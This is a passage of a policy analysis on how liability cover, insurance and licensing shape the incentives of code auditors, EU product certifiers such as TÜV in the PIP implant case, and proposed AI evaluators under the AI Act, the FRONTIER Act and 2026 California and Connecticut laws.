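Sherlock later cut its maximum cover from $10 million to $500,000. For a time it included the smaller cover, called Sherlock Shield, with every audit, but it now charges for Shield, offers it only for code it approves, and limits it to a period the client selects. Sherlock does not guarantee that it will pay or that the funds will be available. Its documentation, updated in October 2026, still lists Shield. The Euler claim is an obvious possible reason for the cuts, but the order of events alone does not prove it.

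The investors' pool also seems to have shrunk. It held about $11 million in Sherlock's early days, but an undated snapshot in Exponential's *Sherlock USD Staking* puts it at $0.3 million. Investors risk at most half their deposits, so a pool of that size could contribute only $150,000 to a claim. Sherlock would have to find the rest of a $500,000 payment elsewhere.

The amount of cover now depends on what the audit finds. Sherlock counts one point for each medium-severity bug and five for each high-severity bug, then multiplies the total by a factor for the type of audit. Code with no points qualifies for $500,000 of cover. In a private audit, where the factor is 1.5, one high-severity bug gives 7.5 points and reduces the cover to $150,000. Two give 15 points and reduce it to $25,000. At 30 points, the cover is $1,000.

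This makes some sense, because code with many known bugs probably has others. The scale also rewards Sherlock for finding bugs, since each one reduces what it might have to pay. But Sherlock could also reduce its exposure by exaggerating a bug's severity, and a client that wants cover has reason to argue that a severe bug is minor. The clients with the worst code, whose depositors most need protection, get almost no cover. An AI evaluator that set its own exposure this way would have very little at stake when it approved the riskiest models.

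### Paying for bugs instead of charging for misses

In August 2022, a month after Euler's faulty repair went live, Sherlock introduced audit contests. Many reviewers examine the same code and compete for a prize pool, which judges divide according to the valid bugs each reviewer reported and how severe they were. Reviewers earn money for reporting flaws instead of losing business. A reviewer who misses a bug loses only the chance of a prize, so people without savings can take part.

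Contests pay little for reviewing code that turns out to be sound, so reviewers have the least reason to enter those where they expect few bugs. Code that is clean except for one catastrophic bug may therefore get little attention. Runtime Verification (2024), a rival audit firm, counted ten contests running at once on the five main platforms. It argued that no leading auditor could study all ten properly and that some contests might attract only junior reviewers.

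Contests also encourage people to submit doubtful findings. Sherlock complained in 2022 that clients of other contests had to sort through hundreds of reports. In its own contests, Sherlock guaranteed one lead auditor's pay so that at least one experienced person would study the code, however many bugs there were.

Sherlock also let reviewers judge each other's reports and deducted points for wrong verdicts. In Sherlock's example, one judge gains 25 points for a correct vote and loses 10 for an incorrect one, ending with 15, while another ends with 5. They split the judges' pay 15 to 5. Judges can lose their earnings this way, but they never have to pay in money of their own. By October 2026 Sherlock had replaced its contests with a service called Audit Engine, and it says an AI system judges the findings there.

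### How to test whether cover improves audits

Sherlock reported no claims in roughly its first year and credited its auditors' skill, but a year without claims is weak evidence of skill. Sherlock named six clients at the time, and even if each had a 10% risk of a covered theft that year, there would have been a 53% chance that none of them had one. Clients also have no easy way to compare auditors, and in June 2025 Sherlock itself called the process of choosing an audit firm opaque.

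Simply comparing the bugs missed in covered and uncovered audits would be misleading, because Sherlock gives the most cover to code in which it found the fewest bugs, and such code may have fewer left to miss. A fairer test would assign cover by lottery after the client and auditor had agreed on the fee, scope and staff, but before the work began. Researchers would then count the serious bugs later found in the exact version audited. The programs in both groups would need to hold similar sums and offer similar rewards for reporting bugs, because money attracts both thieves and honest researchers.

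Measuring the effect of cover by counting thefts alone would take too long. If thieves exploit a missed bug in 3% of uncovered programs and cover halves that rate, researchers would need about 1,500 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Second audits, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would produce results sooner. If second audits found a serious missed bug in 30% of uncovered programs and 15% of covered ones, about 120 audits in each group would be enough.

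### From code to AI models

Sherlock and Euler could agree within a day because both knew which code Sherlock had reviewed and how much the thief had taken. An AI evaluator rarely has either advantage. Developers keep changing their systems, and Euler's loss shows that even a well-meant repair can create a worse flaw. Sherlock owed money only because it had reviewed that repair. If an AI evaluator likewise covered losses only from the exact version it tested, the developer would have to pay for another evaluation after every significant change or lose the protection. A downloadable model is closer to a smart contract because the developer can't alter copies already in circulation, although users can modify their own.

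Harm from AI is also harder to add up than losses from a theft. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, no public ledger will show the total damage. Even in Euler's case, the losses spread to other projects that had deposited money there, including one called Angle, which had deposited more than $17 million. Sherlock's cover pays the client, and Sherlock warns the client's users not to assume they will receive any of the money.

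Shield also covers rewards for people who report bugs in the live program, so a missed bug can cost Sherlock money before anyone exploits it. This feature would suit AI better. An AI evaluator that vouched for a model's safeguards could owe a fixed sum to the first outsider who defeated them on a preserved copy of the version it tested. Nobody would have to estimate any harm, and the reward would give outsiders a reason to look for flaws. The evaluator and developer would need to agree beforehand on what counts as defeating the safeguards, and someone independent of both would have to judge the attempts. The scheme could not cover flaws that are too dangerous for outsiders to search for.

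Such rewards would also make misses easier to trace. In the opening section's invented example, raising the chance of tracing a miss to the evaluator from 5% to 90% would reduce the amount an evaluator must have at risk to motivate thorough work from $100 million to about $5.6 million. That is still 11 times the most Sherlock now offers on any audit.

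## European product certifiers and the insurance rule in the AI Act

Sherlock offered its cover voluntarily and later cut it, but the European Union requires notified bodies to have insurance. These are mostly private firms that check whether risky products, such as heart valves and lifts, meet EU safety rules. A national authority approves each firm and notifies the European Commission, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. If the product passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act extends this system to some AI products.

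Liability insurance pays only what the certifier owes, which depends on what it had a duty to inspect. German and French courts argued over that duty for more than a decade after a breast implant scandal.

### A factory that changed its gel for inspections

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel from NuSil. The fraud ran from October 2002 until French inspectors uncovered it in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that PIP sold nearly a million implants and puts the number of victims at about 400,000, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants later had them removed.

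TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, had been PIP's notified body since 1997. It assessed PIP's quality system, the procedures for designing, making and checking implants. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined and approved the implants' design file. It did not test the implants themselves (TÜV Rheinland, *PIP breast implants*, 2023).

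TÜV inspected PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. It announced its visits, which gave PIP time to switch production to the approved gel and hide the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the final products. It also points out that French criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud.

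The women could recover little from PIP, whose insurance covered only harm in France and French overseas territories. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* explains that the EU's Court of Justice allowed this limit in 2020. The reinsurer Gen Re suggests that the manufacturer's lack of adequate cover was one reason so many victims sued the notified body.

### The ruling in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000 and any future losses, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

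In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records (*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

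The court also held that the work of notified bodies is meant to protect patients, but it left each country's law to determine when patients could claim damages from a notified body that had failed in its duties.

This ruling let a certifier rely on the manufacturer's account until something looked wrong. PIP had concealed its wrongdoing, so the national courts had to decide whether TÜV had missed a warning sign.

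### German courts find no warning sign

The German court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). TÜV had made eight announced visits to PIP between November 1998 and March 2006, and the court found that TÜV had no reason to do more before Schmitt's operation. An American warning about PIP in 2001 concerned implants filled with salt water, and the lower court had found that TÜV learned of it only in 2011. Schmitt's lawyers argued that the product itself was a warning sign because silicone implants were so dangerous and the gel was so easy to swap. The court disagreed because a general risk was not evidence against PIP.

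Schmitt also lost because her lawyers did not explain until the final appeal why a report by the French regulator, which they had filed earlier, showed that PIP needed closer supervision. By then the court could not consider the point, so the ruling leaves open whether there was evidence against TÜV.

In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the same court, the Bundesgerichtshof, made it easier in principle for patients to sue. A German health insurer wanted TÜV to pay about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The court held that patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP, but could claim damages if TÜV had culpably breached its legal duties and harmed them.

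The court reasoned that if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body would risk damages for being too strict but not for being careless, and that allowing patients to sue balances these incentives. This reasoning applies to any examiner paid by the party it examines. An AI evaluator whose only legal duties are to the developer faces the same imbalance.

The right to sue did not help German patients much. By November 2023 the last German claim had failed, and TÜV counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour. TÜV says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

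### French courts find the missing gel

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €3,400 each to about 1,700 women. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that decision in 2015, finding that TÜV had no duty to take samples or start tests, as FDAnews reported. In theory, at least, the women then had to repay the money. In 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, cancelled the 2015 judgment and ordered a new trial in Paris.

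In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, deciding a different group of claims, held TÜV liable, and described this as the first such finding by an appeal court in the PIP affair (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). The Paris court also held TÜV liable in May.

The evidence against TÜV came from PIP's purchasing records. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) sets out the Aix judges' findings. PIP bought none of the approved NuSil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. It had deleted its purchases of industrial silicone from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of the approved gel in their place. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during audits from November 2004 onwards, and some had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

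The Aix judges concluded that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that obliged TÜV to make an unannounced visit. That visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the industrial silicone only when it knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to pick out orders for one gel from orders for many materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that it had no duty to do this unless it already had grounds for suspicion. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as competitors' between 2002 and 2007.

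In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties, but it sent the question of compensation to the Lyon appeal court because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves about dates. They had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, but had also found that TÜV should have noticed the missing gel in November 2004. TÜV noted that the parties could also appeal against Lyon's decisions.

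### How scope decided the result

The German and French courts applied the same EU rule and disagreed mainly about what TÜV had seen or should have seen. In Schmitt's case, checking the business records was outside TÜV's ordinary duties, so the German court did not ask what they would have revealed. The French judges treated the purchasing check as part of the audit TÜV had carried out, and so blamed it for overlooking what the records showed.

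TÜV, like PwC in its audits of Doral Financial, could have been safer if it had looked less closely. It might have had a better defence in France if its auditors had never visited the purchasing department, although a court might then have blamed it for skipping a normal step.

An AI evaluator could similarly confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities without asking for the test logs, which might show that half the tests are missing. Liability would encourage thorough work only if the evaluator were required to check the logs.

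Detecting deliberate fraud also requires different checks from detecting honest mistakes. PIP's written procedures were in order, so reading them more carefully would not have exposed the industrial silicone. Comparing gel purchases with the number of implants could have revealed it, because PIP had not falsified both figures. An AI evaluator could compare a developer's list of safety tests with its records of computer use, if someone other than the testing team kept those records.

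### What TÜV stood to lose

The French courts awarded provisional sums while experts assessed each woman's injuries. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the first Aix award at €3,000 each for more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million in total. In Paris, many of the women were awarded a provisional total of €6,000 each, according to justice.fr (2021), a French court website. Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for many of the victims, estimated in 2018 that awards of €15,000 to all 400,000 victims would total €6 billion, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. That was about three times the TÜV Rheinland group's annual revenue.

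The estimate came from a lawyer pressing the claims, and TÜV is unlikely ever to pay that much. But it shows the range of outcomes an insurer would have had to consider. The same inspections cost TÜV nothing in damages in Germany and, provisionally, tens of millions of euros in France, and in theory they could have cost it billions.

### Medical-device rules after PIP

European regulators responded by changing what notified bodies had to inspect. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that they audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years and compare its purchases of crucial raw materials with the number of finished products, which would have exposed PIP. A binding regulation on medical devices, which took full effect in May 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Auditors must also test a sample of devices or of material from the production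 line. A certifier can therefore no longer argue that surprise visits and product tests are outside its duties.

Governments also became stricter about which firms could certify devices. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies, and the 2021 rules required every notified body to apply again.

The 1993 directive already required notified bodies to carry civil liability insurance unless the state assumed the liability. This duty was in force throughout the PIP fraud, but it did not lead TÜV to compare PIP's gel purchases with its implants. The newer regulation is more specific about the amount of cover, which must match the scale and geographical range of the certifier's work and the risks of the devices it certifies. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for their own potential liability, which addresses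 the gap in cover that led PIP's victims to seek compensation from TÜV.

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017. Only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took full effect, though the number recovered to about 50 by 2025. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and received fewer than 2,000 certificates, and an assessment often took more than a year. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

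Tougher approval is a better explanation for the falling number of certifiers than fear of lawsuits. Most of the decline came before any French appeal court had held TÜV liable in a judgment that stood, and while German courts were rejecting claims. The delays also arose because more than 20,000 existing certificates needed replacing, the new rules demanded more clinical evidence, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. Fear of liability may have discouraged some firms, but the figures can't separate its effect from these larger changes.

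AI regulation could produce a similar shortage even if evaluators faced no risk of loss. If a law suddenly required hundreds of evaluations by approved organisations, developers would compete for the few that qualified, and politicians would come under pressure to postpone the law.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act requires an assessment before a "high-risk" AI system goes on sale, but the developer usually carries it out. The Act prescribes this self-assessment, called "internal control", for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. A company that builds a hiring tool on a large language model therefore doesn't need a notified body to assess it.

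Systems that identify or categorise people by biometric data, such as their faces, are the main exception. If the developer follows the EU's official technical standards in full, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If it doesn't, or if no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. The developer may choose any notified body (Springlex, 2024). When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

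The other group is AI systems that are safety components of products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, or that are such products themselves. They generally go through the assessment that the product law requires, which may involve a notified body.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The general start date had been 2 August 2026. AI certifiers will therefore have little compulsory business before the end of 2027, and insurers will have few claims from which to estimate the risk.

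### Evaluators without an insurance duty

The models that could do the most damage are largely outside this system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and does not require notified bodies to assess them. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases.

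Under the code, qualified evaluators are those with relevant expertise and technical skill, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential business information. The code does not require insurance, and the insurance duty in Article 31 of the Act applies only to notified bodies. A firm that tests whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore does not have to be insured, although a firm that certifies a face-recognition system does. A developer could still require insurance by contract, but the policy might protect the developer more than the public.

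The difference has a practical advantage, because requiring costly insurance could exclude some of the small organisations that do this work. But without insurance, most of them would be unable to pay a large claim.

### What "appropriate" insurance would have to cover

*Article 31* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance for their conformity assessment activities". A notified body is exempt if its member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The article sets no minimum amount of cover and, unlike the regulation on medical devices, does not link the amount to the scale or risk of the work. The national authorities that approve notified bodies have to judge how much cover is enough.

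A policy's headline amount can be misleading because one limit often covers all claims in a year. A €10 million limit looks large compared with the fee for an evaluation, but split among 400,000 victims, it would pay each of them €25. Lawyers' fees may reduce that further if the policy counts them towards the limit.

Professional liability policies commonly cover only claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the insured did the work, and claims can arrive years later. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997, the fraud came to light in 2010, and French courts were still dealing with claims in 2023. If an AI evaluator shut down two years after approving a model, later victims might have no policy to claim on unless a regulator had required the evaluator to buy cover for claims made after it closed.

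The territory a policy covers also matters. PIP's own policy met the needs of a manufacturer in France but not those of patients elsewhere. People can use an AI model anywhere on the day of its release, so a policy limited to Europe would leave out much of the possible harm. Policies may also exclude war, cyberattacks or deliberate misuse, which are some of the dangers frontier evaluators look for. An authority that checked only the insured amount could approve a policy that covered almost none of these dangers.

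### Who stays careful when an insurer pays

Insurance makes victims more likely to receive compensation, but it can remove the evaluator's incentive to be careful, just as investors' capital could at Sherlock. Insurers have several ways to restore part of that incentive. Using the opening section's invented figures, with half of all missed flaws traced to the evaluator, thorough work costs an average of $250,000 more per evaluation, including lost business.

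Suppose each traced flaw leads to a $20 million claim. Claims then average $700,000 per evaluation for shallow work and $200,000 for thorough work. An evaluator that could afford to pay its own claims would save $500,000 by working thoroughly, twice what it costs. If an insurer pays every claim and charges the same premium however thorough the work is, the evaluator saves nothing.

Insurers usually make the policyholder pay the first part of each claim, called the deductible. With a $1 million deductible, thorough work saves the evaluator only $25,000. The deductible would have to exceed $10 million before thorough work saved the evaluator more than it cost, and few AI evaluators could afford that. Raising the premium after a claim has a similar effect, but the increases would also have to total more than $10 million, and a small evaluator could close instead of paying them.

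Premiums encourage thorough work much more effectively if the insurer can recognise it in advance. The insurer could then charge a thorough evaluator $200,000 and a shallow one $700,000, plus its own costs and profit. The $500,000 difference makes thorough work worthwhile even for an evaluator with few assets. Without insurance, an evaluator with $5 million could lose no more than that on a claim, so thorough work would reduce its expected loss by only $125,000. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a judgment-proof evaluator more careful than it would be with only its own money at risk. Insurance also costs far less than a $20 million bond, which would cost $2 million a year at the earlier 10% cost of capital.

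All of this depends on the insurer knowing what the evaluator did. The insurer could read working papers or have another expert repeat some tests, but those checks cost money and may not be worthwhile for an insurer with only a few AI evaluators as customers. It might instead charge every evaluator the premium for shallow work, in which case thorough evaluators would pay too much and might leave.

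An exclusion lets the insurer wait for a claim before checking the work, then refuse to pay if the evaluator skipped a test it had promised to run. If the insurer could always prove this, an evaluator with $5 million in assets would expect shallow work to cost it $175,000 in uninsured claims. That still isn't enough to justify spending $250,000 on thorough work, and the victims would receive at most $5 million of the $20 million they were owed.

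A law can protect the victims by making the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the evaluator, as some countries do with compulsory motor insurance. The insurer would bear the loss if the evaluator couldn't repay it, so it would have a stronger reason to check the evaluator's work before offering cover.

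## The American AI verification laws of 2026 and the contracts of today's evaluators

The European Union makes product certifiers buy insurance, but American lawmakers have relied on the threat of withdrawing official approval. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. Members of Congress proposed a national version, the FRONTIER Act. None of these measures requires an IVO to carry insurance or post a bond, and the FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

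### What an IVO would do under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day. In early September, the bill's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action.

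The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its strictest rules to developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

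The developer would choose its IVO, and the bill doesn't specify who pays. A licence applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the department would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The bill has more explicit payment rules for a separate yearly audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and also applies to somewhat smaller developers. The developer may pay that auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor or IVO with a more lenient one, though the department could prohibit this for IVOs.

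The IVO would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a finished report. Each report would have to describe its scope, its methods and any limits on the IVO's access or information, so an IVO could still limit what it examined, but the department would be able to see that it had. A senior official would have to sign a statement that the report was accurate and complete, that the assessment followed the department's rules, and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest.

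### A licence as a bond

If a model that an IVO verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, the department must revoke the IVO's licence unless the IVO can show that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The IVO must also show that the problem persisted because the developer didn't apply the remedy, and not because of any fault in the IVO's own work.

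This rule is severe because it applies even if the model has harmed no one, and the burden of proof is on the IVO. An IVO that carefully used the best available tests and still missed the flaw would lose its licence, whereas careful work is a defence in a negligence suit. Disclosing a narrow scope wouldn't protect it, because it must have reported the actual problem. An IVO might therefore report every weakness it can think of, much as rating agencies became harsher after 2010.

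The rule also gives an IVO a reason to hide flaws it discovers later, as a large bond would. The bill requires the IVO to report within seven days that an earlier approval no longer holds. But the developer had no warning at the time, so the IVO can't blame the developer for ignoring one. Read literally, the bill then requires the department to revoke the IVO's licence, even if the developer fixes the problem at once. Staying silent would be illegal, but the IVO would lose its licence only if someone found out. Congress could avoid this by letting an IVO keep its licence if it promptly reports its own mistake.

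A licence works in some ways like a bond, because an IVO that loses its licence also loses the future income from licensed work. The IVO doesn't have to tie up capital to put that income at risk, and it can't move the income out of reach beforehand.

But a licence is worth little to an IVO with few clients. In the incentive model from the opening section, suppose each client's future business is worth L and a client leaves when it gets bad news. If a missed flaw comes to light, the IVO loses its licence and therefore all n of its clients, so the exposure B is n × L. Thorough work can then pay only if s × n × L is greater than L, where s is the chance that a missed flaw comes to light. This means n must be greater than 1/s. If half of all missed flaws come to light, the IVO needs at least three clients. If only one in twenty does, it needs at least 21, and there may not be that many companies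 in the world that meet the bill's spending threshold. An IVO with one client would always expect to lose less business by approving a flawed model than by reporting the flaw.

The department could improve these odds by finding more of the missed flaws. The bill lets it order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but doesn't make such checks routine.

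The threat of revocation could also make IVOs refuse dangerous clients. Suppose an IVO has four safe clients, each worth $2.5 million in future profit, and a riskier developer would bring in the same amount. If taking the new client carries a 30% chance of losing the licence, the IVO's expected profit would fall from $10 million to 0.7 × $12.5 million, or $8.75 million, so it should decline. If the penalty were a $2.5 million fine instead, the expected cost would be only $750,000 and the IVO should accept. IVOs could therefore still refuse risky clients even if they were protected from lawsuits.

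If only two or three organisations hold licences, the department may also hesitate to revoke one, as prosecutors hesitated to destroy KPMG. To allow for a shortage at the start, the bill would give developers up to a year to hire an IVO after the department licenses the first one with room for clients. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs there are and how much work they can take on.

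### Who could still sue an IVO

With one exception, the FRONTIER Act would bar anyone from suing an IVO, under federal or state law, for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The IVO would only need to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, however well or badly it did the work.

The exception is for people whom the IVO's "willful misconduct" kills or seriously injures. The bill borrows its definition of that term from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition requires more than recklessness. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit.

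The victim must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter test than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. An IVO that acted consistently with its duties under the bill and the department's rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. The victim also can't demand the IVO's internal documents until the court has considered any motion to dismiss the case. Many claims would probably fail at that stage, because those documents may be the only evidence of what the IVO knew.

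The exception doesn't cover property. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $3 billion of equipment but hurt nobody, the owners could recover nothing from an IVO that had deliberately lied about the model.

The immunity's limits produce some odd results. An IVO might face a negligence claim over an accident that killed 40 people but not over one that killed 4,000. The immunity also doesn't seem to cover false alarms. If an IVO wrongly warned of a catastrophe and the developer delayed a release, the developer could try to sue for lost revenue, because no catastrophe would have occurred. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let patients sue product certifiers partly to avoid this imbalance.

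The auditors who carry out the separate yearly audit don't need a licence, and the bill gives them no immunity. Subcontractors take on the IVO's duties for the work they do but may not share its immunity, because that provision mentions only licensed IVOs. A small specialist lab that ran tests for a large licensed firm might therefore be easier to sue than the firm.

An IVO would have little to lose under the bill except its licence. The bill forbids it from knowingly misrepresenting anything, but the fines, which can reach $1 million a day for each violation, apply only to developers. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, however, so the official who signs the report may worry more about prosecution than about anything that could happen to the IVO.

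The bill would block states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk audits, which would probably end Illinois's audit requirement. It would leave general laws in force and give developers no immunity, so victims could still sue them for negligence.

### How California dropped its immunity for developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. Some accounts in July had called one of them, SB 813, dead.

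The first version of SB 813 would have given developers a powerful reason to seek certification. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813* (2025), certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered companies that used a certified AI system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

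The certifier would have lost only its official designation, however serious its misconduct. The committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards. In the incentive model, the defence would have raised L, because a developer would pay a lot for a certificate that protected it from lawsuits.

The bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a plaintiff could have overcome with evidence to the contrary. By July 2026 the presumption had also been removed, judging by the list of provisions in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

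The penalty for certifiers became less specific as well. The 2025 version would have let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The final law leaves the procedures for suspending or ending a designation to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must write them by January 2028. The agency must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on a certifier's competence. Failing to detect a danger isn't on the list, though the agency could treat it as a sign of incompetence.

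SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Without the legal defence, a developer gains less from being certified, so it has less reason to hire an IVO at all or to shop for a lenient one.

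### California's register of auditors

The second law covers auditors who check whether AI systems have the internal controls that state law requires. From January 2029, they must register with the state before selling or carrying out such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Like SB 813, the law doesn't itself require anyone to commission an audit.

The auditor must give the client a report that describes any gaps in the evidence and anything in scope that it did not assess. It must also sign a statement that it followed the law. If it breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no fine of its own. A wrong conclusion is not in itself a violation, so an auditor that followed recognised standards but missed a serious flaw could keep its registration.

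Some provisions would make poor work easier to trace. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, twice as long as under the FRONTIER Act, and may not punish employees who report violations. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website. But the law doesn't require auditors to send their reports to the state, so officials may not see a bad audit unless someone complains.

Legislators weakened one safeguard against collusion. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. A developer could still reward a lenient auditor with a job the following month, provided they had not discussed it during the audit.

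The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade associations opposed AB 1405 in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee. They wanted auditors to face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. That would protect developers from bad auditors, but it could also reduce the number of auditors and delay any requirement to hire one. Neither California law creates a new right to sue auditors or protects them from existing negligence law.

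### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot from July 2027 to June 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure whether the models it verifies meet that level. The department then agrees on the scope and minimum standards with each IVO.

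A developer can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or damaged property, but only for harms within the IVO's approved scope. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

This gives developers an unusual reason to want a broad assessment. An IVO is responsible for less if it checks only a few harms, but its verification is then useful in fewer lawsuits. Clients may therefore pay more for a broader scope, which could partly offset the IVO's incentive to narrow it. Even with a broad scope, the testing may not be thorough.

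Connecticut's rule on harm is more lenient than the FRONTIER Act's. The state may revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes a type of harm that the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. An IVO with sound methods could therefore keep its approval after an accident. It also risks less by reporting its own mistake before anyone is hurt, although the state can act on other grounds, such as an ineffective verification process.

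The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. If no serious harm involving a verified model has occurred by then, the evaluation will reveal little about whether the threat of revocation works. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier, says the pilot is in a different Connecticut bill, HB 5222, so the final terms may differ from these. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs but has not set up a programme.

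The main differences between the measures are as follows. None of them sets a fine for verifiers.

| | FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes, the largest ones | No | No | No |
| Can a missed danger cost the verifier its status? | Yes, even if it was careful and nobody was harmed | Perhaps, as evidence of incompetence | Only if the auditor also broke the audit rules | Yes, if it causes harm and reveals deficient methods |
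| Must the government remove the verifier? | Yes | No, under procedures due by 2028 | No | No |
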